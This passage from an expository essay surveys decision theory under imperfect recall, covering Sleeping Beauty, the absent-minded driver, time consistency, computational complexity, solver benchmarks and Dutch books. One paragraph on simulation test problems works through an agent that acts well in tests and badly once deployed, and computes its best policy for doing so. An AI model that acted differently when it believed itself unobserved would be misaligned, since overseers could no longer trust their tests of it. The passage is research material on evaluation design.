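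A causal theorist may not need linked choice, because thirding already makes the best plan stable. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this strategy extends, starting with Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, it has left the box empty. The agent can take only the closed box or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, because the predictor has already made its prediction.

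But suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, so the agent gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation. Taking only the closed box causes the predictor to fill it if the agent is the simulation, and costs $1,000 if the agent is real. The expected gain is 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500, so a causal agent takes one box without supposing that a single choice controls both the prediction and the act. Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to cases where other parts of the world depend less directly on the agent's policy, provided they change smoothly enough as the policy changes. They also show that if the dependence has sudden jumps, in some cases no reasonable self-locating beliefs will always reconcile causal choice with the best policy.

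## Stable but inferior policies, and the search for the best one

The best policy is always stable against a change to one decision, but so are some worse ones. Beauty could get stuck on a worse policy in Three Awakenings, where she kept pressing Right for $100. The reason is easier to see in a smaller game.

### Two choices that have to match

Beauty wakes twice, with no coin toss, and forgets the first waking before the second. Each time she presses Left or Right. She gets 2 if she presses Right both times, 1 if she presses Left both times, and 0 otherwise. If she presses Right with probability q at each waking, her score is

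U(q) = 2q² + (1 − q)²

Always pressing Right scores 2, which is the most she can get.

Suppose she is awake and expects to press Right with probability c at the other waking. Pressing Right is worth 2c to her and pressing Left is worth 1 − c, whichever waking this is. Right is better if c is above 1/3, and Left is better if it is below. So three policies are stable: always pressing Left, always pressing Right, and pressing Right with probability 1/3.

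| q | Value of Right now | Value of Left now | Score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The policy q = 1/3 is stable even though no policy scores lower. The slope of U is 6q − 2, which is zero there, but the curve bends upwards, so the point is a minimum. An agent who considers one decision at a time sees only that neither button is better. Her indifference is also fragile, because if she becomes slightly more confident of pressing Right at the other waking, she will want to press Right at this one too. Always pressing Left is more robust, because she will still prefer Left if she has small doubts about what she does at the other waking.

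With linked choice, her decision counts for both wakings, so she compares the scores themselves and chooses q = 1.

### Two choices in different information sets

Linked choice solves this game only because both wakings belong to the same information set. In Example 3 of Piccione and Rubinstein, the agent chooses L or R, forgets which it chose, and then chooses l or r. It can tell the two decisions apart, so each has its own information set. *Imperfect-Recall Games* uses a tree of this shape with the payoffs of Beauty's game: 2 for R and r, 1 for L and l, and 0 for a mismatch.

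The best policy is (R, r), but (L, l) is also stable. If the agent expects to choose l later, L is worth 1 now and R is worth 0. If it believes it chose L earlier, l is worth 1 and r is worth 0. Linked choice does not help, since neither set gives the agent a second decision to link. Even if (R, r) were worth a million, an agent who expected to choose l would still choose L, so a stable policy can be worse than the best one by any factor.

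An agent with perfect recall would not get stuck with an inferior policy. It would choose r after R and l after L, so at the first decision it would compare 2 with 1. Piccione and Rubinstein note that, with perfect recall, a policy is optimal if the agent cannot improve it by changing its action at any single information set, assuming it has reached that set.

In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues give a problem that separates all three standards. The agent chooses L, C or R at one information set, which it visits again if it chooses L, and X or Y at another. It gets 5 for the sequence (L, R, X), 1 for (R, Y), and 0 otherwise.

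| Policy | Score | Stable if it can change one decision | Stable under linked choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | yes | no |
| R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| L or R with equal chances, then X | 1.25 | yes | yes |

If an agent expects to choose C and X, it gains nothing by choosing L just once, because it will choose C on its second visit. It also gains nothing by choosing R just once, because X will follow. Linked choice lets it change its choice on both visits together, and choosing L and R with equal probability raises the score to 1.25. But if the agent expects to choose R and Y, it would have to change its behaviour at both information sets to do better.

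### What planning adds

The agent in Example 3 may see at its first decision that (R, r) is better. But if it has been expecting to follow (L, l), switching to R now gets it 0 unless it also switches to r later, and by then it will have forgotten that it changed its mind. It can safely choose R only if it has reason to think it will later choose r.

A planning stage supplies that reason. Before acting, the agent can compare complete policies and choose (R, r). At each decision it then expects its other choice to follow the plan, so following it is best. Unlike the absent-minded driver, who needed an argument for keeping to his plan, this agent would keep to either (R, r) or (L, l) and needs a way to settle on the better one.

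The agent might not need an actual planning stage if it can work out at each decision which plan it would have made. That seems reasonable when one plan is clearly best. But if (L, l) were also worth 2, the agent could work out that its two choices should match and still not know which pair to aim for. Only something settled beforehand would help.

The same difficulty arises for a team that cannot communicate. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, defend the approach in which a player controls only the present action. They consider it especially relevant to organisations because it prevents coordination among the members, but accept that it is less suitable where a player has more control over future actions. For the haulage firm, the approach describes what employees can do once they are on the road, but not what the firm can achieve by writing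 their instructions.

### Slopes and peaks

Finding the best policy means finding the global maximum of U, a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities. Its degree is at most the largest number of decisions on any path. The probabilities at each information set must be non-negative and add up to 1.

As the proof about optimal policies showed, a policy is stable against one-decision changes if every action it uses at an information set has the highest slope of U available there. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these policies are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the maximisation problem, the points that pass the standard first-order test for a constrained maximum.

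Every peak passes the test, but so do some points that are not peaks. One is the dip at q = 1/3, and another is the policy "C, then X". If the agent moves a small probability ε from C and divides it equally between L and R, its score rises by 5 × (ε/2)². This gain is proportional to ε², so the slope at the starting point is zero.

Linked choice is a stricter test and harder to check. Comparing pure actions is no longer enough, because the payoff can be a high-degree polynomial in the new probabilities. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that no easy general check is known.

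### How hard it is to find each policy

With perfect recall, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, even if an approximate answer is enough. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and we know that either some policy reaches a given target or every policy misses it by at least 0.1. Deciding which is true is still NP-complete.

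Finding the best policy can be hard because the agent must choose one rule for a repeated decision or because it must coordinate many different decisions. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard with a single information set that the agent visits repeatedly. It is also NP-hard without absent-mindedness, in trees where the agent has only two actions at each information set.

The table gives the results for a single agent. At fine precision, the number of correct digits required can grow with the size of the problem, while the error permitted at coarse precision shrinks much more slowly.

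| Task | Fine precision | Coarse precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some policy reaches a target score | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a policy stable under linked choice | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
| Find a policy stable when one decision can change | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

(The linked-choice results assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set.)

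PLS and CLS are classes of search problems that always have a solution, because repeated improvements must eventually end, although that may take a very long time. PLS covers searches among discrete options, and CLS covers continuous ones. Researchers believe that CLS is the smaller class, so stability against one-decision changes is probably the easier kind to find at fine precision. The 2023 paper left open exactly how hard it is to find a linked-choice solution, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* settled this for cases where the number of actions is limited. Without that limit, there is probably no fast general method for finding one, even at coarse precision.

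Finding the best stable policy is also NP-hard, because the best policy overall is itself stable. An agent therefore cannot avoid the hard problem by searching only among stable policies.

Some kinds of forgetting are easier to plan for. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) studies players whose forgetting can always be traced to forgetting their own earlier actions. Such a player can find a best response in polynomial time, probably because an agent who has settled on a pure plan can infer its forgotten choice from the plan, as in Example 3. That example also shows that a problem can have an inferior stable policy even when the best one is easy to find.

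### Stability with several players

A single agent always has a stable policy, because some policy has the highest score and that policy passes both tests. This argument does not carry over to games. Lambert and colleagues describe an absent-minded driver who is fleeing from a policeman. She can leave at either of two exits or stay on the highway, and a camera at the second exit ensures that she is caught there. The policeman waits at the first exit with probability w and farther along the highway otherwise. If she continues with probability p at each exit, her chance of escaping is

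p²w + (1 − p)(1 − w)

For any w above 0 this curve bends upwards in p, so she does best by either always continuing or always exiting. (At w = 0 she should always exit.) But if the policeman expects her to exit, he waits at the first exit, and she should continue. If he expects her to continue, he waits on the highway, and she should exit. So the game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

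The game does have an equilibrium if the driver can change only her present action. In this equilibrium, she continues with probability 0.62 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.45. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium of this kind. Their proof relies on thirding, and they leave open whether the result holds under other belief rules. Under linked choice, a game may have no equilibrium. This game has none because the driver and the policeman have one information set each, so an equilibrium under linked choice would have to be a Nash equilibrium, which the game lacks.

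With this stable policy, the driver escapes only 38% of the time. She would escape 55% of the time against the same policeman by always exiting, and 0.62 is the worst probability she could choose. Her position is like Beauty's at q = 1/3, where the slope is zero because the score is at its lowest.

### Searching in practice

In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested how well existing algorithms perform on problems of this kind. They built 61 decision problems, the largest with about 23 million nodes. Some model the testing of AI agents in simulations, where a test is informative only if the agent cannot tell it from real use or remember earlier tests. Others involve finding suitable people under privacy rules that require the system to forget. For example, a medical system that looks for blood donors might have to delete what it learned about anyone unsuitable. The rest, fewer than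 half, are randomly generated trees.

One of the simplest simulation problems already has an inferior stable policy. An agent can act well or badly. Before deploying it, the tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent acts well, a second with probability 4/5. Acting badly in a simulation ends the process with a payoff of 0. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for acting badly and 1 for acting well. If it acts well with probability g each time, its score is

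(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g)

where the first bracket is its chance of being deployed. The best policy is to act well about 55% of the time, for a score of 2.43. Always acting badly scores 2, and it is stable if the agent can change only one decision. An agent that expects to act badly at every other point gives probability 4/5 to being in the first simulation. Acting well there would get it deployed one time in five, for an average of 2. In deployment, acting well is worth 1. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, which is less than 2.

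The researchers ran Gurobi, a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes, and several methods that look only for a policy that can't be improved by changing a single decision. Gradient descent, used here to maximize, repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that increases expected utility fastest. AMSGrad is a version that adapts its step sizes. Regret matching keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture, then sets the new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. Its variant RM+ resets negative totals to zero.

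| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi did not finish any simulation problem with more than about 100,000 nodes, or any other problem with more than about 20,000. Regret matching was often much faster than plain gradient descent. On a random tree with 13 million nodes, RM+ converged in under 18 minutes, while gradient descent had not converged after four hours. AMSGrad came closer to regret matching. It converged most often but matched the best value less often. It also had an advantage because the researchers tried 27 settings and reported the one that converged fastest, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune.

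These results were experimental, and at first there was no proof that regret matching would converge on such problems. According to Tewolde and colleagues, *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) shows that a form of RM+ does converge to an approximately stable policy, and that ordinary regret matching can take exponentially long.

Convergence does not guarantee a good policy. On the simulation and privacy problems that Gurobi finished, the faster methods found policies as good as Gurobi's, but they did worse on the random trees. On one with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi took 25 minutes to find a policy worth 0.53, while the other methods typically converged within seconds to policies worth about 0.50.

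Since any given policy is easy to score, an agent can search from several starting points and keep the best result. In Beauty's matching game, a gradient method that starts with q below 1/3 ends at Left, but the chance that twelve random starts all fall below 1/3 is about one in 530,000. Restarts are less effective for some problems in a family described in the study's appendix, such as one with the score (x¹⁰⁰ − 0.01)²/0.01, where x is a probability. The score is 98 at x = 1 and only 0.01 at x = 0, yet a gradient method that starts below about x = 0.955 moves to x = 0. Twelve random starts would all fall in that range 58% of the time.

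## Forgetting information without repeating a decision

The driver's difficulty arises because he makes the same decision twice, but an agent that forgets something it has learned can also want to abandon its best plan, even if it makes each decision only once. Piccione and Rubinstein show this with their Example 2, which *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* calls the match-nature game.

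In a coin version of the problem, the agent sees a fair coin land and can then stop, for a payoff of 2, or go on. If it goes on, it forgets how the coin landed and has to call heads or tails. If the coin landed heads, the payoff is 3 for calling heads and −6 for calling tails. If it landed tails, the payoff is 4 for calling tails and −2 for calling heads. The agent must make the same call in both cases because it no longer knows how the coin landed.

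| After heads | After tails | Call | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | go on | tails | 3 |
| go on | stop | heads | 2.5 |
| stop | stop | none | 2 |
| go on | go on | heads | 0.5 |
| go on | go on | tails | −1 |

The two remaining pure policies score 0 and −2, and randomising cannot help because there is no absent-mindedness. The best plan is therefore to stop after heads, continue after tails, and call tails. An agent that follows this plan can safely forget how the coin landed, since it only has to make a call after tails.

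If the coin lands heads, the plan gives the agent 2, but going on and calling heads would give it 3, so it wants to change both decisions. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent wants to go on and call that side, but no policy includes both calls. This problem therefore has no time-consistent policy.

### What the agent has learned

At its first decision, the agent knows where it is, so thirding and halving give the same answer. Unlike the driver, it also has new information, which is a good reason to reconsider.

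With full memory, the agent would already plan to go on after either result and call whatever it saw, for an average of 3.5. The forgetful agent cannot plan to do that because it will not remember the result when it makes the call. If it sees heads and can get its later self to call heads without passing on the reason, going on is worth 3. If it can't, its later self will follow the plan and call tails, and it will lose 6.

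Piccione and Rubinstein think a complete model should specify how far the agent can use what it knows now to influence its later choice, and whether it can choose when to decide. An agent that can wait to see the coin before settling on a call does better than one that must decide beforehand.

### Battigalli's restriction

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, doubts that the agent could change its later call. When it makes the call, it will have seen no sign that it departed from the plan, so it will assume that it followed the plan, infer that the coin landed tails, and call tails. Battigalli thinks this is even clearer for a team in which one player sees the coin and another makes the call. If the first player goes on after heads, the second will take this as a signal that the coin landed tails. If the first player had some way to correct that belief, the tree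 should include it, and the problem would be different.

He therefore proposes a weaker test, constrained time consistency. An agent reconsidering its policy may change its present action and what it would do at any information set that the old policy never reaches. It must treat its behaviour at every other information set as fixed. With perfect recall this test is equivalent to ordinary time consistency, and the best policy always passes it. In the coin problem, an agent that sees heads can no longer change the call, because its plan reaches that decision after tails. It therefore compares 2 for stopping with −6 for continuing, and stops.

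The policy worth 2.5 also passes. An agent that expects to call heads does best by going on after heads and stopping after tails, so it has no reason to change either decision. Battigalli finds the same pattern in his version of the problem, where the best policy is worth 4 and another that passes is worth 3.5.

The second kind of change matters if the agent plans to stop whichever way the coin lands, and expects that it would call heads or tails with equal chances if it had to make a call. Going on would then be worth −1.5 after heads and 1 after tails. Both are less than the 2 it gets by stopping, so the plan is stable if the agent can change only its present action. But the plan fails Battigalli's test, which also lets the agent revise the call because the plan never reaches it. After heads, the agent would do better to go on and call heads, which is worth 3.

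Battigalli allows this on the grounds that an agent who unexpectedly has to make a call will know that it has abandoned its plan, and may be able to work out what it is now trying to do. That seems optimistic here, because the agent would gain by abandoning the plan after either result, so it can't tell from having to make a call which result it saw. Battigalli discusses the same doubt for another example. He thinks such a signal is more likely to work between two selves of one person than between two people, and that whether it works also depends on the payoffs.

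His argument also assumes that the agent remembers its plan. As in Example 3, this assumption matters if two plans are tied for best. Halpern and Pass create such a tie by changing the payoffs after tails to 3 for calling tails and −6 for calling heads. A cautious agent that forgets its plan might then stop regardless of what it sees, and get a payoff of 2 instead of 2.5.

### An order without a description

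In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein accept Battigalli's test for teams whose members have trouble communicating. But they point out that someone who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer in the field might be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery officer but still able to tell him whether to open fire. Similarly, a person who reads a report too detailed to memorise might remember only what it led them to decide.

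This seems right about memory, since a conclusion can be much shorter than the evidence for it. But an artillery officer who receives an order is in a different position from one who does not, and the decision tree should represent that difference. In the coin problem, an agent that can remember "call heads" or "call tails" has two information sets at the call instead of one. It can continue after either result and score 3.5, as it would with full memory. It no longer needs to depart from its plan, because the plan can include remembering the right call.

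Halpern similarly argues in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that the inconsistency disappears once the modeller states whether the agent can switch policies and whether it keeps track of the one it is using. If the agent remembers that it has switched to calling heads, it can infer that the coin landed heads.

### When forgetting does no harm

Under some kinds of forgetting, a policy is still optimal if and only if it is time consistent. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this (Proposition 2) for problems without absent-mindedness in which, whenever a chance move separates two ways of reaching an information set, the agent has passed through the same information sets on both. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, calls this requirement occurrence memory, which means that a player recalls everything he observed but may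 forget what he did.

For example, suppose an agent sees whether the day is dry or wet, which are equally likely, and hides a key under the mat or the flowerpot. Later it remembers the weather but not where it put the key, and it can look in only one place. On a dry day, it gets 3 for finding the key under the mat or 2 for finding it under the pot. On a wet day, it gets 1 for the mat or 4 for the pot. If it looks in the wrong place, it gets nothing. The best policy is to use the mat on dry days and the pot on wet days, which gets 3.5 on average. Seeing the weather gives the agent no reason to change this policy. But if it had planned to use the pot on dry days, then on seeing a dry day it would want to change both the hiding place and the later search, so that policy is not time consistent.

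The coin problem violates the condition because the agent can reach the call from the information set where it saw heads or from the one where it saw tails, depending on chance.

The proof shows why this matters. Suppose the agent, at some information set X, finds a better way to behave from then on. It could have included the change in its original plan unless the change affects a later information set that the plan also reaches without going through X. If the condition holds, the two routes to that later set must have split at one of the agent's own decisions, not at a chance move. A pure policy takes only one branch at that decision, so the agent can plan for the route it uses without making anything worse on the other.

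Conversely, a time-consistent policy does as well as possible from each of the agent's first decisions onwards. The agent's actions can't affect its chance of reaching those decisions, so the policy also has the highest score at the planning stage.

Kline reports that the equivalence also holds under a weaker condition, a-loss recall, which allows the agent to forget observations as long as it also forgets some action of its own. But the equivalence holds only if the agent can also revise its later behaviour. Under Battigalli's restriction, using the pot on dry days would pass the test for the same reason the inferior pair of choices in Example 3 was stable.

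### A time-consistent policy that is not the best

If the condition fails, a policy can be time-consistent without being optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein show this with Example 6. The version here has the same structure, but its payoffs are only illustrative. An agent comes to a red door and a green door, in an order set by a fair coin toss. It can stop at either door or go on, but at each door it can't remember whether it has already passed the other. It gets 3 for stopping at the first door it reaches, 0 for stopping at the second, and 2 for going past both.

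The best policy is to stop at either colour, which guarantees 3. But if the agent expects to go past both doors, then at the red door it gives probability 1/2 to having already passed the green one.

- If it stops, it expects 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5.
- If it goes on but decides to stop at the green door should that still be ahead, it expects 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.
- If it keeps to its policy, it gets 2.

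The same calculation applies at the green door, so going past both doors is time consistent, although it yields 1 less than the best policy.

In Example 3, the inferior pair of choices was stable only if the agent could change just one decision at a time. Here the agent can revise everything it has yet to do and still finds no improvement. To benefit from stopping at the red door, it would have to be sure it had not already passed the green one. When planning, it can ensure this by deciding to stop at both doors.

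The agent can't tell how the coin landed just by seeing a door, but it might be able to if it also considers its policy. If it plans to go past the red door and stop at the green one, then at the red door it can infer that it came there first. When it reaches the green door, it no longer knows which door came first. Piccione and Rubinstein use this to explain why the problem falls outside Proposition 2.

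### Choosing a policy that stays optimal

The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982 for games with perfect recall. It requires each player's policy to be optimal from every information set onwards, including those that play never reaches. Under the same definition, the coin problem, which involves imperfect recall, has no sequential equilibrium. Even when a sequential equilibrium exists, another policy can be better. Kline gives a single-player problem whose only sequential equilibrium has an expected payoff of 3/2, although another policy has an expected payoff of 2.

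Halpern and Pass aim for a definition that suits players who choose a policy in advance and commit to it. The policy must still be optimal at every information set, but they consider only changes that result in another policy, which must prescribe the same behaviour throughout each information set.

To do this, they define what it means for one information set to come after another. A set Y comes after X if the agent must pass through X before reaching any point in Y. When the agent reconsiders at X, it can change its behaviour only at X and at the sets that come after it. In the coin problem, the call does not come after "has seen heads", because the agent can also reach it after tails. An agent that sees heads therefore cannot change the call, and it keeps to the plan.

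They also replace the agent's belief about where it is with the probability of reaching each point, given that it reaches the information set. These probabilities need not add up to 1. For the driver, this has the same effect as Halpern's rule of revising only on the first visit, so his plan remains optimal.

The policy worth 2.5 also passes this first version of the test. Halpern and Pass therefore let the agent reconsider at several information sets together. The call comes after "has seen heads" and "has seen tails" taken together, because the agent must go through one of them to reach it. So the agent can revise all three decisions at once, and the inferior policy fails. Adding a trivial decision before the coin toss has the same effect, because all the other decisions then come after it.

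Their final definition agrees with Kreps and Wilson's for games with perfect recall. Every equilibrium that satisfies it is also a Nash equilibrium, so for a single agent it selects only policies that are best at the planning stage. Every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, provided players can also randomize among behavioural strategies at the start.

### Re-planning as a different game

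Halpern and Pass do not rule out re-planning during play, but they argue that it changes the game, because an agent that switches policies must remember the switch.

They represent re-planning with a reconsideration game, in which chance occasionally gives the agent an opportunity to choose a new policy. If the agent gets this opportunity, its later decisions belong to new information sets, because it remembers having reconsidered. Suppose that in the coin problem this happens with probability ε just after the agent sees the coin. The best policy is to follow the original plan if there is no opportunity to reconsider, and otherwise to go on and call whatever the coin showed. Its score is

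(1 − ε) × 3 + ε × 3.5 = 3 + ε/2

The agent's behaviour is consistent, because it can choose this whole policy in advance, including what to do if it gets to reconsider. Similarly, as ε approaches zero, the driver's best policy approaches continuing with probability 2/3 normally and 1/3 when he reconsiders, and it was the 1/3 that looked like a departure from his plan.

Halpern and Pass stress that this model rests on several assumptions, including that the agent reconsiders at most once and remembers its new policy. They can also drop the assumption about memory by putting the later decisions back into their original information sets. Then an agent that sees heads and gets a chance to reconsider cannot tell its later self about the change. For small ε, it expects to call tails as planned, so it stops and takes 2.

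## Sure losses from bets made decision by decision

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned in passing that a bookmaker could exploit anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, philosophers have long debated what Ramsey meant to show and whether a convincing version of the argument exists. Some have extended the argument to rules for changing beliefs, using bets offered at different times.

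An agent who refuses every bet ends up with 0. If it accepts each bet because that bet looks good at the time, but the bets add up to a loss however the coin lands, its separate decisions amount to a policy that is worse than refusing in every case, not only on average.

### Two books against Beauty

Hitchcock (2004) used a book of this kind in *Beauty and the Bets* to argue that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. On Sunday the bookmaker offers her an even bet of 15 on tails. Each time she wakes, he offers her an even bet of 10 on heads.

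| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A causal halfer considers each of these bets fair. When she wakes, she gives heads a probability of 1/2 and considers only the bet in front of her, which has an expected value of 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0. The bookmaker can add a small bonus to each bet so that she prefers to accept it, and she still loses overall.

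Beauty may realise that she will take the bet twice if the coin landed tails, but she still accepts it. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, reproduces a 2010 calculation by the philosopher Briggs. If Beauty is sure that she accepts at her other waking, accepting now and refusing now both look about 5 worse than they otherwise would, so accepting still looks better by exactly the bonus.

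Briggs also found a book against evidential thirders. In a version with larger stakes, the bookmaker offers an even bet of 25 on heads on Sunday. At each waking he offers a bet that wins 10 on tails and loses 30 on heads. An evidential thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win twice if it landed tails, so she values accepting at 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 30 = 3.33. If the coin lands heads, she wins 25 and loses 30. If it lands tails, she loses 25 and wins 20. She is down 5 either way. (Briggs's own Sunday bet is 15, and the waking bet wins 5 or loses 20, plus small bonuses.)

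The Sunday bet is fair in both books, so it evens out Beauty's loss across heads and tails without changing her average result. Suppose always accepting the waking bet yields a total of H on heads and T on tails. If the bookmaker adds a Sunday bet that pays (T − H)/2 on heads and costs the same amount on tails, both totals become (H + T)/2, which is the ex ante score of always accepting. So whenever Beauty would accept a waking bet with a negative score, the bookmaker can turn her average loss into a certain one.

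Piccione and Rubinstein had already used a bet of this sort against halving in 1997. In their fifth example, an agent that always continues reaches either one decision point or two, with equal chances. At each point it can accept an agreement that pays $1.10 if there is only one point and costs $1 if there are two. An agent that uses halving values the agreement at 5 cents and accepts every time, so it gains $1.10 if there is one point and loses $2 if there are two. Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump'", because the agent loses 45 cents per run on average. The loss would be certain if the agent also took a fair bet at the start that wins $1.55 if there are two points and loses $1.55 if there is one.

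### Why two pairings escape

The table gives the value that each kind of Beauty places on accepting the waking bets when she wakes.

| | Wins 10 on heads, loses 10 on tails | Loses 30 on heads, wins 10 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal choice, halving | 0 | −10 |
| Evidential choice, thirding | −10 | +3.33 |
| Causal choice, thirding | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Evidential choice, halving | −5 | −5 |
| Ex ante score of always accepting | −5 | −5 |

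Causal thirders and evidential halfers refuse both bets. Briggs proved that neither can fall for a Dutch book, and Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, condenses the proof into one condition. Let P(W) be the probability of a coin result W at the planning stage, N(W) the number of times Beauty wakes if W occurs, and X(W) what one bet then pays her. Both kinds of Beauty accept the bet if

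Σ P(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0

As in the driver's case, each calculation accounts for the repeated decisions only once. The evidential halfer multiplies the payoffs by N(W), while the causal thirder multiplies the probabilities by it. Both get the same sum, which is the ex ante score of always accepting. Beauty's limit of 2/3 for the ticket on tails also came from this score.

Both therefore accept a waking bet only if accepting it every time has a positive score, and they also judge the Sunday bet by its average. A package of bets with positive scores has a positive score, so it can't lose for certain. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer derives the causal thirder's immunity from his result about additive games and lists what it requires. Beauty must know from the start which bets she will be offered. Her bets must not affect her later wakings or how other bets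 turn out. She must also be offered the same bet at any two wakings she can't tell apart.

### Beliefs and betting odds

Hitchcock's Dutch book may not count against halving, since it works only against a halfer who reasons causally. Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002 that someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 need not accept even odds on it. An evidential Beauty knows that her choice settles two bets if the coin landed tails, so she wants better odds. As Conitzer recounts, Kai Draper and Joel Pust later used this point to show that Hitchcock's Dutch book fails against evidential halfers.

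The odds you should accept can also differ from the odds that match your beliefs, even when you forget nothing. Suppose a bookmaker offers you a bet of 10 on heads at even odds, but doubles your stake if the coin lands tails. You should refuse, and nobody would infer that you think heads has a probability of 1/3. In 2006, Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb based an objection to Hitchcock on this kind of gap, since the number of bets Beauty makes depends on the coin she is betting on. Draper and Pust found the objection unconvincing, although they had their own doubts about Hitchcock's argument.

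The objection seems to protect the belief that heads has a probability of 1/2, but not the causal halfer's decision. She thinks she is settling a single bet of 10, with no doubling, so she has no reason to ask for better odds.

Draper and Pust built another book, in which the number of bets doesn't depend on the coin. The bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday and then offers her a bet. A halfer who follows Lewis's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. Suppose the Monday bet wins 12 on heads and loses 20 on tails. She values it at 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 20 = 1.33, so she accepts. If she had already taken an even bet of 16 on tails on Sunday, she loses 4 however the coin lands. Evidential reasoning doesn't help her, since she makes only one such decision. A double halfer or a thirder would refuse the Monday bet.

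#### Blaming causal decision theory

Zhang defends halving by rejecting causal reasoning in Beauty's case. A causal theorist normally holds fixed something that has already happened, such as the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but on Monday Beauty hasn't yet made her Tuesday decision. This isn't a strong objection, since a causal theorist can also hold a future decision fixed if nothing Beauty does now will influence it, and her Monday choice won't influence her Tuesday one because the drug makes her forget it.

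Zhang also argues that a causal halfer need not lose any money, because if she knew about the bets in advance, she would foresee the loss and could refuse to take part in the experiment. But she can already avoid any loss by refusing the bets. On Sunday she would pay nearly 5 to avoid offers that she will be free to turn down, which suggests that something is wrong with how she expects to choose. If she turned down only the Sunday bet, she would no longer be certain to lose, but her average loss would still be 5.

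Zhang's third point is that the causal halfer's mistake grows with the number of wakings. With 100 wakings after tails, she would still regard each bet as fair, even though accepting them all would win her 10 on heads and lose her 1,000 on tails. Zhang concludes from these points that Beauty should reason evidentially and be a halfer. The bets alone don't support being a halfer, because a causal thirder refuses them too.

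*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* instead defends causal reasoning, using a game in which two players each decide whether to open a box. Two causal players both open their boxes and lose $5, while two evidential players leave theirs closed and gain $5 on average. But a causal player does better by opening her box whatever her partner does. If her partner opens a box, she would lose $15 on average by leaving her own closed, and if her partner were evidential, she would gain $15 on average by opening it. She does worse than the evidential players because she has a worse partner, much as a causal agent in Newcomb's problem finds an empty box.

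This may excuse the players in that game, but it doesn't fully excuse a causal halfer who accepts Hitchcock's bets. A causal thirder in her position is also partnered with herself at the other waking but loses nothing, so the causal halfer's loss depends on her beliefs as well as her decision theory.

### What the bookmaker knows

Hitchcock also described a book that appears to work against thirders. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on heads. On Monday he sells her one for 20 that pays 30 on tails, which looks like a fair price to a thirder. She loses 5 on heads (15 − 20) and 5 on tails (−15 + 10).

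But the bookmaker must not offer the second ticket on Tuesday, because if he did, Beauty would buy it twice after tails and gain 5 overall. So he has to know what day it is, which Beauty doesn't. As Conitzer notes, losing to someone with inside information doesn't show irrationality, since a bookmaker who had seen the coin could beat anyone. And if Beauty knows that he offers this ticket only on Mondays, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. She then gives tails a probability of 1/2 and refuses.

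Hitchcock's test for a fair book is whether a bookmaker who sleeps, wakes and forgets along with Beauty could carry it out. His book against halfers passes because the bookmaker makes the same offer at every waking. The test applies to the whole arrangement, so a book would still be unfair if the bookmaker didn't know the day but an assistant stopped him from making the offer on Tuesday.

The forgetful passenger's $30 ticket is a bad buy at the start, where it is worth $25 to him, but a good one at an intersection, where it is worth $33.33. A bookmaker could apparently exploit this change. At the start, he pays the passenger $26 for his promise to pay $100 if the car reaches the end of the road. At the first intersection, he sells the passenger the same promise for $33. The two promises cancel out, so the passenger loses $7 wherever the car goes.

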